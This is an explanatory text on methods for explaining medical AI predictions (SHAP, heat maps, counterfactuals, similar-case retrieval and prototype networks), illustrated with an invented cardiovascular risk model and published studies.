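Many medical inputs measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the developers of the invented model add a second blood pressure reading that always equals the first. One version might put the full weight of 0.02 on the old reading, and another might put 0.01 on each. Both versions predict the same risk for any given patient, but the blood pressure scores are +0.40 and 0 in the first version and +0.20 and +0.20 in the second. A doctor who saw two small scores at the bottom of the list might conclude that blood pressure hardly mattered.

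*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily in this way between creatinine and the kidney filtration rate, or between systolic and mean blood pressure. Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, measured how unstable a ranking can be. Their models predicted slow walking, weak grip or poor balance in 1,961 Mexican adults, and the 20 inputs included weight, height, waist size and body mass index (BMI), which is calculated from weight and height. BMI ranked 12th, but when they repeated the analysis on resampled data, its 95% interval ran from 8th to 20th, so readers can learn very little about BMI on its own from the ranking.

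The simplest remedy is to add up the scores of inputs that belong together. In the example above, "blood pressure" gets +0.40 in both versions of the model. *Novel TMS-derived metrics enable machine learning classification of major depressive disorder* did this with two overlapping measurements from brain stimulation. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's 79 inputs into broader clinical factors, for patients and clinicians discussing the risk of arm swelling after radiotherapy. Their scores came from the model's rules rather than SHAP, but the same kind of grouping works for both.

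Grouping also shortens the list. A designer can then show only the top three or four groups, with a final line for everything else so that the scores still add up. The groups should be ones that doctors already use, and each measurement's score should remain available to anyone who needs to check it.

Overlapping inputs cause a second difficulty when SHAP fills in values for the inputs it has not yet added. The common version draws these values from other patients without regard to the values already in place. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* shows that this can produce combinations with little or no training data, such as an adult's weight with a toddler's height. The model's output for such combinations may be meaningless, but SHAP still includes it in the average.

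The alternative is to draw only values that fit with what is already known about the patient. An input that the model does not use can then receive credit. If the records also noted grey hair, which the invented formula does not use, grey hair would get a positive score, because it suggests an older patient and older patients have a higher risk. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the purpose. According to *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), the common version suits explaining the model, and the alternative suits exploring relationships in the data. A clinician checking a recommendation needs the common version, since credit for an unused input would send them to check the wrong thing.

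### Scores that nobody can act on

Age has the highest score when the invented patient is compared with the average patient. A doctor can use that to check whether the prediction makes sense, but the patient cannot change their age. A long bar marked "age" at the top of the screen may suggest that little can be done, even though smoking and blood pressure together contribute more (+0.96) than age does (+0.70).

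The designer can separate inputs that a person could change from those that nobody can, or compare the patient with people of the same age. Either way, a high score for a changeable input is not a recommendation to change it. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, found that embryo quality and the woman's age were important to its predictions, but cautions that this does not show that changing a factor would change the chance of a live birth. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* adds that an input may score highly because it stands in for an unrecorded cause.

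Someone who wants to know how a change would affect the model's prediction should run the model again with the new value, because an attribution doesn't measure that. The invented patient's smoking score is 6.4 percentage points, but if the patient were a non-smoker, the formula would give a risk 11 points lower. That is 14%, not the 19% a reader would get by subtracting the score. The score is smaller than the actual drop because SHAP compared the patient with someone who is already one-fifth a smoker, and because it averaged over different orders of adding the features, including some where smoking was added while the risk was still low.

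*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mistake. A doctor sees that age has a SHAP score of −0.22 for a 43-year-old and about zero for a 53-year-old, and concludes that the younger patient's predicted risk would rise with age. This is right for a model that only adds up the separate effects of its inputs. In other models, the scores of the other inputs can also change with age, and in one of the paper's examples the prediction falls as the patient gets older.

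Their remedy is an "explanation card" that accompanies the scores. The software varies the age of each of the 50 patients most similar to the current one and plots the range of resulting changes in the prediction. If the range is narrow, the doctor can read the age scores as a trend. If it is wide, the card includes a warning against doing so. This makes the company supplying the explanation, which has access to the model, responsible for checking whether SHAP is misleading, instead of expecting the doctor to know. A version for patients could be much simpler, with wording such as "the model gave a higher risk partly because you smoke" and separate advice, taken from clinical studies, on what quitting achieves.

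### A heat map shows where, but not what

A bright patch over the lower lung looks the same on the map whether the network detected an infection or a tube lying across that area. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own example, a photograph that their network labelled "tiger cat". Grad-CAM easily located the cat, but its map was too coarse to show why the network chose that kind of cat, so they combined it with a finer method that picked out the stripes and pointed ears.

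Finer maps can help in medicine too. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, along with some suspicious features. A more detailed gradient map of the same network also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. A designer can show both maps beside the uncoloured image so that the radiologist can see what lies under the highlighted areas. Even with a sharper map, the radiologist still has to guess what the network responded to in a highlighted area. Finding out requires changing that part of the image and running the network again.

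### Catching a model that uses the wrong input

Attributions have three advantages over the other forms of explanation. SHAP and LIME need only the model's outputs, so they work on almost any model, including one that a hospital has bought and cannot inspect. Attributions shown as a ranked list or a coloured image take seconds to read. Most importantly, an attribution can reveal that a model relies on something with no medical meaning.

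In the best-known case, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained neural networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). The 408 X-rays of infected patients came from journal figures and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis. They did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain.

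Heat maps for neural networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the markers that show radiologists which side of the body is which. To test whether the networks relied on these markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose in the image that received the marker more typical of infected patients. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

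Testing at another hospital would not have revealed every shortcut. The networks also used the patient's position in the image, which differed between infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish data too, so this shortcut still worked there. The heat maps pointed to a fault that accuracy figures alone could have missed. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* reports a similar case, in which Grad-CAM showed that a COVID-19 model relied heavily on the letter "R" printed in the corner of an X-ray.

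In both cases, the fault was found by researchers, who could look for a pattern across many images. DeGrave and colleagues could also edit the images to confirm it. A clinician usually sees one heat map for one patient and cannot swap the markers. Developers should therefore collect attributions over many patients before release, have radiologists look for highlighted areas with no medical meaning, and alter those areas to see whether the prediction changes.

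## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation for the invented patient has to bring the risk down from 25% to below the 20% treatment threshold. If only one input may change, these are the smallest whole-number changes that do so:

| Change | New risk | Could the patient make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure of 135 instead of 150 | 19.8% | Possibly, with treatment |
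| Non-smoker instead of smoker | 14% | Only in part: a person can quit but will still have smoked for years |
| Age 55 instead of 60 | 19% | No |

SHAP ranked age first when it compared this patient with the average patient. The counterfactuals show that any one of the three changes would have altered the result, including the two that a person has some influence over.

The counterfactual "if you were 55" is useless as advice, but it can help a clinician check the recommendation. If the date of birth in the record is wrong by five years, the patient may not qualify for treatment. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) treats checking a model as a separate goal from "recourse", the researchers' term for advice on how to get a better result.

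A pressure of 135 leaves almost no margin, since the model gives a risk of 20.1% at 136 and blood pressure varies by more than one point between readings. A designer can instead search for a lower risk, such as 18%, which would require a pressure of 129.

### How the software searches

With three inputs, anyone can find these changes by hand. For larger models, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into an optimisation problem:

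min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the patient's data, x′ is the changed version, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term is a penalty for missing that output, and the second is the distance between the real patient and the changed one. The software starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

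The distance adds up the changes in all the inputs, after dividing each by how much that input normally varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, and half of all people lie within that distance of the median. Suppose it is 10 mmHg for blood pressure and 8 years for age. Lowering the pressure by 15 mmHg carries a penalty of 15 / 10 = 1.5. With a target of 20% and λ at 100, leaving the patient unchanged carries a penalty of only 100 × 0.05² = 0.25, so the change isn't worth making. With λ at 1,000, that penalty rises to 2.5, and lowering the pressure becomes the better option.

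Making the patient five years younger counts as a change of only 5/8, or about 0.6, so a search with no restrictions would return the age of 55 rather than the lower pressure. The formula also fails for smoking. Only a fifth of the invented population smokes, so the median deviation is zero and the software would have to divide by zero. The developer has to decide by hand how much a change in smoking counts.

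The choice of distance can change the answer. Wachter and colleagues show this with a model that predicts law students' grades. With a plain squared distance, the counterfactual gave one student an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that ends at about 4. With the median-weighted distance, the grade average stayed the same and the entrance exam score changed.

### Validity, few changes and plausibility

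Researchers have since added requirements to the original formula. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the wanted result for it. The squared penalty is an awkward way to ensure this because it also penalises overshooting, as with the non-smoker's 14%, which is six points past the target. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses a version that requires the result to change and then minimises the distance.

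A usable counterfactual also changes few inputs, since a doctor can judge two changes but not sixty. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Isa, Boukari and Aliyu, 2026) compared five methods by how many inputs they changed. The model used 62 inputs to sort patients with breast cancer into low and high risk. For each of 60 patients the model put at low risk, each method looked for changes that would make the model predict high risk.

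| Method | How it finds a counterfactual | Inputs changed, on average | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA-CF (the researchers' own) | Follows combinations seen in training patients, then undoes every change it does not need | 2.37 | 100% |
| NICE | Copies inputs one by one from the nearest high-risk patient | 11.87 | 100% |
| FACE | Returns the nearest high-risk patient | 55.68 | 100% |
| Wachter-style | Adjusts inputs step by step towards high risk | 61.62 | 98% |

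DiCE, which tries random changes weighted by each input's importance, produced valid counterfactuals for only a third of the patients. Much of FCA-CF's advantage came from undoing unnecessary changes. Its average rose to 5.05 without that step, but only to 3.32 without the restriction to observed combinations. Other methods could also undo unnecessary changes.

The comparison is unfair to the original Wachter method because Isa and colleagues used a squared distance, whereas Wachter and colleagues recommend a median-weighted one, which leaves most inputs unchanged. Isa and colleagues also defined "high risk" by rules about tumour stage, lymph nodes, spread and receptors, all inputs to the model. A counterfactual could therefore succeed by raising the tumour stage, and a doctor would learn nothing new from it. No clinician judged the results, and the researchers did not measure plausibility.

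A plausible counterfactual describes a patient who could exist. Changing one input at a time can produce an impossible patient, for example by raising someone's weight but not their body mass index. The usual remedy is to keep the search close to real patients' data, though this can require changing more inputs. In *GenFacts*, Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) argue that keeping changes few is not enough to make a counterfactual useful. In their tests on recorded hand gestures and handwriting, people found the counterfactuals from a method designed for realism the easiest to interpret.

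### Swapping in another patient's recordings

Plausibility is harder to achieve for recordings over time, such as a heart trace, because small independent changes to thousands of points produce a signal that no body would generate. CoMTE, a method from Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, avoids inventing signals. Ates and colleagues built it to diagnose faults in supercomputers, but it works in the same way for a patient with several recordings:

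1. The software finds stored patients whom the model correctly puts in the wanted class, and picks those most similar to the current patient.
2. It takes one of these stored patients and tries replacing each of the current patient's recordings with the matching one, such as heart rate for heart rate. It keeps the swap that most raises the probability of the wanted class.
3. It adds further swaps from the same stored patient until that probability reaches 95%.
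4. It repeats the search with the other stored patients and keeps the best result.

The quantity to minimise resembles Wachter's, with the number of swaps in place of the distance:

(1 − f(x′))² + λ × number of recordings swapped

Here f(x′) is the probability of the wanted class. A solution always exists if the model is confident enough about the stored patient, because swapping every recording turns the current patient into the stored one. The explanation uses only real recordings, but may combine them in a way that does not occur in any real patient. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists finding the relevant variables as CoMTE's strength and coarse timing as its weakness. For example, if the software replaces a whole day of heart rate, the doctor does not learn which hour mattered.

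*UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to electrocardiograms (ECGs) with 12 leads, each of which records the heart from a different angle. The software had to swap an average of 2.93 segments to turn an abnormal result into a normal one. Seven clinicians gave the explanations an average score of 3.69 out of 5 for how far they clarified the signs of each abnormality.

In one failure, the swap removed the signs of a left bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signals, but introduced a different kind of block. In two recordings of an abnormally slow heart, the network classified the altered trace as normal although the rate was still about 50 beats a minute. Most of the clinicians rated these explanations as misleading. The explanations may still describe the network faithfully, since they show that it will classify a slow heart as normal. A developer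 would want to see these cases even if a clinician on a ward would not. Li and colleagues attribute many such failures to inconsistent labels in the data.

Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, distinguish validity, which means that the network's output changes, from clinical plausibility, which means that a clinician would recognise the change in the trace as medically meaningful. Their method starts from a typical real recording of the target class and copies into the patient's trace only the parts needed to change the network's output. Another version first stretches the recording so that its heartbeats line up with the patient's, which makes the two traces easier to compare.

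Every counterfactual was valid before this alignment, but only 81.3% were valid afterwards. The rate after alignment was 98.9% when the wanted class was a heart attack and 13.2% when it was hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), for which the software had only 23 suitable recordings to choose from. Even the aligned counterfactuals changed 78% of the signal.

The three clinicians the researchers interviewed expected a heart attack to show up in the leads that face the damaged part of the heart. They became concerned when the software changed other leads. In some cases, though, the parts it unexpectedly changed contained subtle features that the clinicians thought they might have missed.

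### Adding or removing disease in an image

The smallest change to an image that alters the result is usually worthless as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues note that changes too faint for a person to see can make a network relabel an image, probably because the altered image falls outside the distribution of real images. A radiologist would see two X-rays that look identical but have different diagnoses.

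Developers use a generative model, a network that produces realistic images, to redraw the patient's X-ray with or without signs of disease. They train it to produce an image that looks like a real X-ray, gets the other label from the diagnostic network, and keeps the rest of the patient's anatomy the same. One such method, GANterfactual, turns X-rays with pneumonia into healthy-looking ones and vice versa. Its developers tested it on people without medical training.

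Unlike a heat map, a pair of images can show how an area changed, such as a cloudy patch that clears. If a printed letter in the corner also changes, the diagnostic network may be relying on it. But the generative model can also alter details that the diagnostic network ignores, so a visible difference does not prove that the network used it.

This may be why Geiger and colleagues got better results using their generated healthy images as baselines for Integrated Gradients than using them directly as explanations. The attribution can filter out differences that don't affect the prediction.

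### Restricting the search to what a person can change

When a counterfactual is used as advice, the software must also leave out changes that nobody can make. Karimi and colleagues distinguish this requirement from plausibility. The invented patient, who is 60, cannot become 55, even though a 55-year-old with the same other values is plausible.

*Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (Bezerra, Viana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this restriction affects an explanation. The Framingham score is a points table for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The researchers generated all 22,000 combinations of its input ranges and explained each in two ways.

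One explanation was a minimal sufficient reason, a set of inputs that guarantees the risk category whatever the other inputs are, and that loses this guarantee if any input is removed from it. For the invented patient, the set contains all three inputs, because changing any one of them can bring the risk below 20%. The other was a counterfactual, which lists the inputs to change to reach a lower category.

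| Input | In minimal sufficient reasons | In counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98.2% | 0% |
| Systolic pressure | 92.4% | 43.7% |
| Smoking | 71.2% | 12.9% |
| Total cholesterol | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Treatment for blood pressure | 51.2% | 31.3% |

More than three-quarters of the sufficient reasons needed at least five inputs, while 82% of the counterfactuals needed only one or two. The counterfactuals are also closer to what a doctor would discuss with a patient. The figure for age is 0% only because Bezerra and colleagues excluded age and sex from the counterfactuals in advance. The percentages give rare and common combinations equal weight, so they do not describe the patients in any clinic.

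### Why a counterfactual is not a treatment effect

The last row of that table can mislead. In the Framingham table for men, a man with an untreated blood pressure of 150 gets 2 points. If he starts a drug and his pressure falls to 135, he gets 3 points even though the drug worked, because the table gives more points for a treated pressure than for an untreated one.

This can be correct as a prediction. People who take these drugs have often had high blood pressure for years, so they may well have more heart attacks than untreated people with the same reading. But anyone who read the points as causal effects would tell the man to stop his treatment. If his other inputs stay the same, stopping the drug is the only change of treatment that can lower his score. Patients therefore cannot use the 31.3% to decide what to change.

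The invented model's smoking weight has the same limitation. The 0.7 compares smokers with non-smokers of the same age and blood pressure, rather than people who quit with people who carried on. Many of the non-smokers may never have smoked, and they may also differ from smokers in diet, income or alcohol use, none of which the formula includes. The 14% therefore applies to a non-smoker of the same age and blood pressure, not to this patient after quitting this year.

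People easily mistake what would change an AI's prediction for what would change the real outcome. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments with 364 members of the public, who advised a friend on raising his salary. Some saw only an AI's prediction that he earned less than £30,000. Others also saw counterfactuals, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if he had owned an office plant. Those who saw the counterfactuals more strongly recommended acting on the factors, even though they did not rate them as better predictors of salary.

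A note saying that the AI and its explanations reflected correlations, not causes, brought the recommendations back to the level of the group that saw only the prediction. The experiments were not medical, and patients may have firmer beliefs about smoking than about office plants. Still, such a note is easy to add.

Counterfactual wording can also persuade people to change a decision. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on how people imagine alternatives, reports that about a third to nearly half of participants switched to an AI's choice after reading that the other option would have turned out worse in earlier cases. The matching causal explanation, that the AI's choice had led to good outcomes, did not seem to have this effect. If the AI is wrong, people persuaded in this way are over-relying on it.

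### What would justify the advice

To turn a counterfactual into advice, a developer needs causal assumptions that the prediction model does not contain, including how an action affects the other inputs. Karimi and colleagues proved that acting on a counterfactual reliably produces the patient it describes only if the changed inputs do not affect any others. In their example, a loan applicant earns $75,000 and the counterfactual is a salary of $100,000. If people save 30% of what they earn, $85,000 would be enough to get the loan, because the raise also increases the applicant's savings. Similarly, if quitting smoking lowered the invented patient's blood pressure by 5 mmHg, the model would give 13% instead of 14%.

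Calculating such knock-on effects requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable responds to the others. Karimi and colleagues also have to assume that no unrecorded factor influences several of the variables at once. In medicine, people rarely know the equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that without the true equations nobody can guarantee that a recommended action will change the result. A method can offer at most a high probability that the action will work, and even that depends on partial knowledge of the causes.

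Patients want to lower their actual risk, so correctly forecasting the model's new output is not enough. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, describe actions that change only the output as "fooling the predictor". For example, a drug that brings down a fever could lower a model's estimate of infection without curing the infection. König and colleagues therefore require that a recommended action improve the real condition. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) reports that existing methods are typically still designed to change only the prediction.

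For the 14% to be a fair estimate of what quitting would achieve, all of the following would have to hold:

- Smokers and non-smokers with the same recorded inputs do not differ in any other way that affects their risk.
- The non-smokers in the data have the same risk as people who have just quit.
- Quitting does not change blood pressure, or the software includes that change.
- The model's estimates are accurate for patients like this one.

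The second condition almost certainly fails for a 60-year-old who has smoked for decades. Lowering blood pressure with a drug is better supported because randomised trials have measured its effect, but the estimate should come from those trials, not from the weight of 0.02 in the formula.

Some researchers build models specifically for treatment questions. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) presents a system that predicts how a patient's condition would develop under each candidate treatment plan. These predictions suit treatment decisions because they let clinicians compare the plans. But when such a model learns from ordinary records, it depends on an assumption like the first one in the list, because doctors choose each patient's treatment for reasons that the records may not contain.

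### Who chooses among valid counterfactuals

The invented patient has many valid counterfactuals, including combinations such as a pressure of 140 at age 58. Ates and colleagues compare this to the film *Rashomon*, in which the characters give conflicting accounts of one incident. Wachter and colleagues suggest showing several different counterfactuals, which their method can find by starting the search from different random points.

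If the software shows only one counterfactual, the distance formula determines which one. Suppose the developer excludes age from the possible changes, and lowering blood pressure to 135 counts as a distance of 1.5. The patient reads about smoking if the developer has set the distance from "smoker" to "non-smoker" at 1, but about blood pressure if it is set at 2. Neither the doctor nor the patient would know that this number existed. The distance should reflect how hard a change is for the particular patient, who knows more about that than the developer does.

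The clinicians whom Mozolewski and colleagues interviewed preferred to see one counterfactual at a time, rather than a long list, and to choose which alternative to look at. For the invented patient, the screen could let the doctor select an input and then show the value at which the recommendation changes. If the doctor selects "non-smoker", the screen could also show that the risk would stay below 20% up to a pressure of 170.

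Restricting counterfactuals to changeable inputs can also hide what the model relies on. In the law school example, some counterfactuals for Black students changed their race as well as their exam score, which exposed the model's bias. Software that never changes race would not have revealed this bias. Wachter and colleagues also warn that an input may still matter even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Developers and clinicians who check a model should therefore search over all its inputs, and keep the restricted search for conversations with patients.

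## Prototypes and similar past cases

Unlike a counterfactual, a similar past case can show what happened to a real patient. For the invented patient, a doctor could look at past patients of similar age and blood pressure and see how many had a heart attack or stroke.

### Finding similar patients

Similar-case retrieval has three steps:

1. The software encodes each patient as a list of numbers. For a short record, these can be the inputs themselves. For an image or a long record, a neural network produces the list, which researchers call an embedding.
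2. It measures the distance between the current patient's list and every stored one.
3. It returns the stored patients at the shortest distances, the "nearest neighbours", along with their outcomes.

Suppose the clinic has three stored patients. The software divides differences in age by 10 and differences in blood pressure by 20, so that neither dominates because of its units. It counts a difference in smoking as 1, then combines the three:

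distance = √[(age difference / 10)² + (pressure difference / 20)² + (smoking difference)²]

Patient A is two years older than the invented patient and has a pressure 5 mmHg lower, which gives √(0.2² + 0.25²) = 0.32. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with a difference in smoking counted as only 0.2.

| Stored patient | Age | Systolic pressure | Smoker | Heart attack or stroke within ten years | Distance, smoking counted as 1 | Distance, smoking counted as 0.2 |
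|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 145 | yes | yes | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| B | 57 | 155 | yes | no | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| C | 61 | 150 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.22 |

If the screen has room for one case, the first setting shows a smoker who had a heart attack or stroke, and the second shows a non-smoker who stayed well. The model's 25% estimate and the stored records are the same in both, so whether the doctor is shown an alarming or a reassuring case depends on the setting, a number the doctor never sees.

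The invented formula gives a reason to prefer the first setting, because smoking adds as much to the log-odds as ten years of age. The distance counts ten years as 1, so it should also count smoking as 1. A developer can check for this kind of mismatch between the distance and the model by running the model on the retrieved patients. The model gives A a risk of 26%, B 23% and C only 15%, so C is a poor illustration of why this patient qualifies for treatment.

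Three patients are too few to estimate a risk. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) retrieves 50 similar patients and counts their outcomes. For one severely ill patient, 20 of the 50 had gone to intensive care and 13 had died within 28 days. Even with 50 patients, if the true risk were 25%, chance alone could easily put the observed share anywhere from 14% to 38%. "13 of 50" is therefore a better label than "26%", because it shows the doctor how few patients the figure comes from.

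### How the encoding changes the neighbours

For images, nobody sets the weight of each input by hand, but the choice of encoding has a similar effect. *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* (2025) describes a system that searches 282,564 photographs of skin lesions and returns the five closest. When the search used an embedding of the image alone, the results looked similar to the original lesion but sometimes differed in size, and one was much larger. When the researchers added a question about the lesion's area to the input, the search returned lesions of more similar size. Size helps to predict whether a lesion is malignant, so a close match in colour and shape could mislead a doctor if the sizes differ.

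A simple way of finding similar patients can work better than a more sophisticated one. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three ways of finding similar patients to help predict death and readmission. The best measured how much two patients' recorded medical concepts overlapped, using only each patient's last two visits, and it beat a neural network's embedding of the whole history. The researchers point out that closely related conditions, such as sepsis and septic shock, can carry very different risks.

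Developers can use the neighbours to find such problems. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) suggests looking at the neighbours of cases that a nearest-neighbour method got wrong, which often shows how to improve the distance measure.

### How a prototype network reaches a diagnosis

A prototype network learns a set of examples during training and classifies each new image by comparing it with them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. They tested it on birds and cars, but it works the same way on a scan:

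1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers that describes one part of the image.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length and belongs to one class. The software measures the distance d between the prototype and every cell, converts each distance into a similarity score, and keeps the highest of the 49 scores.
3. It multiplies each prototype's score by a weight and adds up the results for each class. A standard formula then turns the totals into probabilities.

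The similarity score is log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)], where d is the distance and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a score of 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7.

Suppose a network for lung nodules has four prototypes, each with a weight of 1 for its own class. A new scan scores 2.4 for "spiky edge" and 0.7 for "uneven texture", the two malignant prototypes. It scores 0.9 for "smooth edge" and 0.5 for "even texture", the two benign ones. The malignant total is 3.1 and the benign total is 1.4, which gives an 85% probability that the nodule is malignant. The explanation shows the same four scores next to the matching parts of the images. A real ProtoPNet doesn't name its prototypes, so the reader has to work out what each one represents.

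During training, the software pulls parts of each image towards the prototypes of the correct class and pushes them away from those of other classes. It then replaces every prototype with the closest part of a real training image from the same class, so that it can show each prototype as a picture. On the bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes.

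### Examples that decide and examples that illustrate

ProtoPNet uses its prototypes to reach the decision, so deleting the "spiky edge" prototype from the nodule network would lower the probability of malignancy from 85% to 33%. Retrieval often runs separately from the model. The retrieved cases then only illustrate the prediction, and deleting all the stored cases would leave it unchanged. The researchers who retrieved 50 neighbours state that their examples do not establish how the model makes its predictions.

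Retrieval can also be part of the decision. *NECA* (2026), a system for predicting deterioration in intensive care, gives its prediction model four event rates from similar past patients. In a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, the neighbours' votes alone determine the answer. Cases the model used can look identical on a screen to cases it did not use, so the label should make the difference clear: "the model compared this scan with these cases" or "these cases look similar, but the model did not use them".

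### Ten clinicians and a prototype network

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a version of ProtoPNet with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, a doctor in specialist training. The participants estimated gestational age, or how far a pregnancy has progressed, from an ultrasound image of the fetal head. None had trained to do this by eye, because sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart.

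The researchers adapted the network to choose among 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide, and removed its smallest weights. Four prototypes then accounted for 80% of the network's reasoning on average, up from 42%, so a clinician could see most of that reasoning on one screen.

Each participant judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart.

| Stage | What participants saw | Average error | Estimates within the model's range | Confidence (1 to 5) |
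|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The image | 23.5 days | 35% | 3.18 |
| 2 | The image and the prediction | 15.7 days | 70% | 3.33 |
| 3 | The image, the prediction and the explanation | 14.3 days | 73% | 3.39 |

The prediction brought most of the improvement. The further drop of 1.4 days with explanations was not statistically significant, and ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice may also have helped. The network's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its predictions.

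Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six participants improved, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. One of the two who improved most agreed with 49% of the predictions in the second stage and 98% in the third. This participant wrote that seeing which area the model used had improved their trust and understanding. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. They wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

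Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used this information to decide which staff should see the explanations. Self-reported trust did not change significantly between the second and third stages, while willingness to use such software in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the whole study.

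Nicolson and colleagues also devised a measure of appropriate reliance for tasks where the answer is a number. For each image, it is based on whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and whether the clinician then revised their estimate towards the model's.

| | Clinician moved towards the model | Clinician did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model was closer to the truth | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
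| Model was no closer | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, and the difference was again not significant. In the third stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

The measure needs no arbitrary cut-off for a "correct" prediction, but it scores only whether the clinician was right to move towards the model's estimate, regardless of whether the final estimate improved. Suppose the true age is 210 days, the clinician first estimates 200 and the model gives 224. If the clinician then settles on 210, the final estimate is exactly right, but the measure counts it as over-reliance because the model's error was larger than the clinician's initial error. Researchers who use the measure should also report the change in error.

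### When the match looks wrong to a person

One of the sonographers complained that the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the test image. This can happen because ProtoPNet compares lists of numbers, and parts of two images can have similar numbers without looking alike. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) showed people prototypes and the parts of new pictures that the networks had matched to them. The pictures were of birds, cars and other familiar subjects. People accepted only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches as similar, and the best of the seven methods tested reached only 43%.

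Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) produced such mismatches deliberately in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. After they added noise too faint to see, a network matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach, with a higher score than for the head. They also trained networks on photographs that were compressed for half the species. When they tested the same pictures without compression, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same. The networks had partly learned to recognise the compression, but the explanations did not show this. Something similar could happen if most scans of a disease came from a hospital that compresses its files. A radiologist would also find a bad match harder to spot in a scan than in a photograph of a bird.

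Even a convincing match doesn't show whether the network compared shape, colour or texture. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers in *This looks like what?* and described the gap between human judgements of similarity and the similarity a network computes as unresolved. They also reported that prototype networks for medical images learn many irrelevant prototypes. Developers can have clinicians inspect the prototypes and remove the irrelevant ones before release, which is easier than checking every future explanation.

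Another remedy is to train the encoding on human judgements. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people which of two chest X-rays looked more like a third. They trained a network on these answers and the diagnoses. Other people without medical training then judged whether X-rays showed pneumonia, seeing each one beside the nearest healthy image and the nearest pneumonia image.

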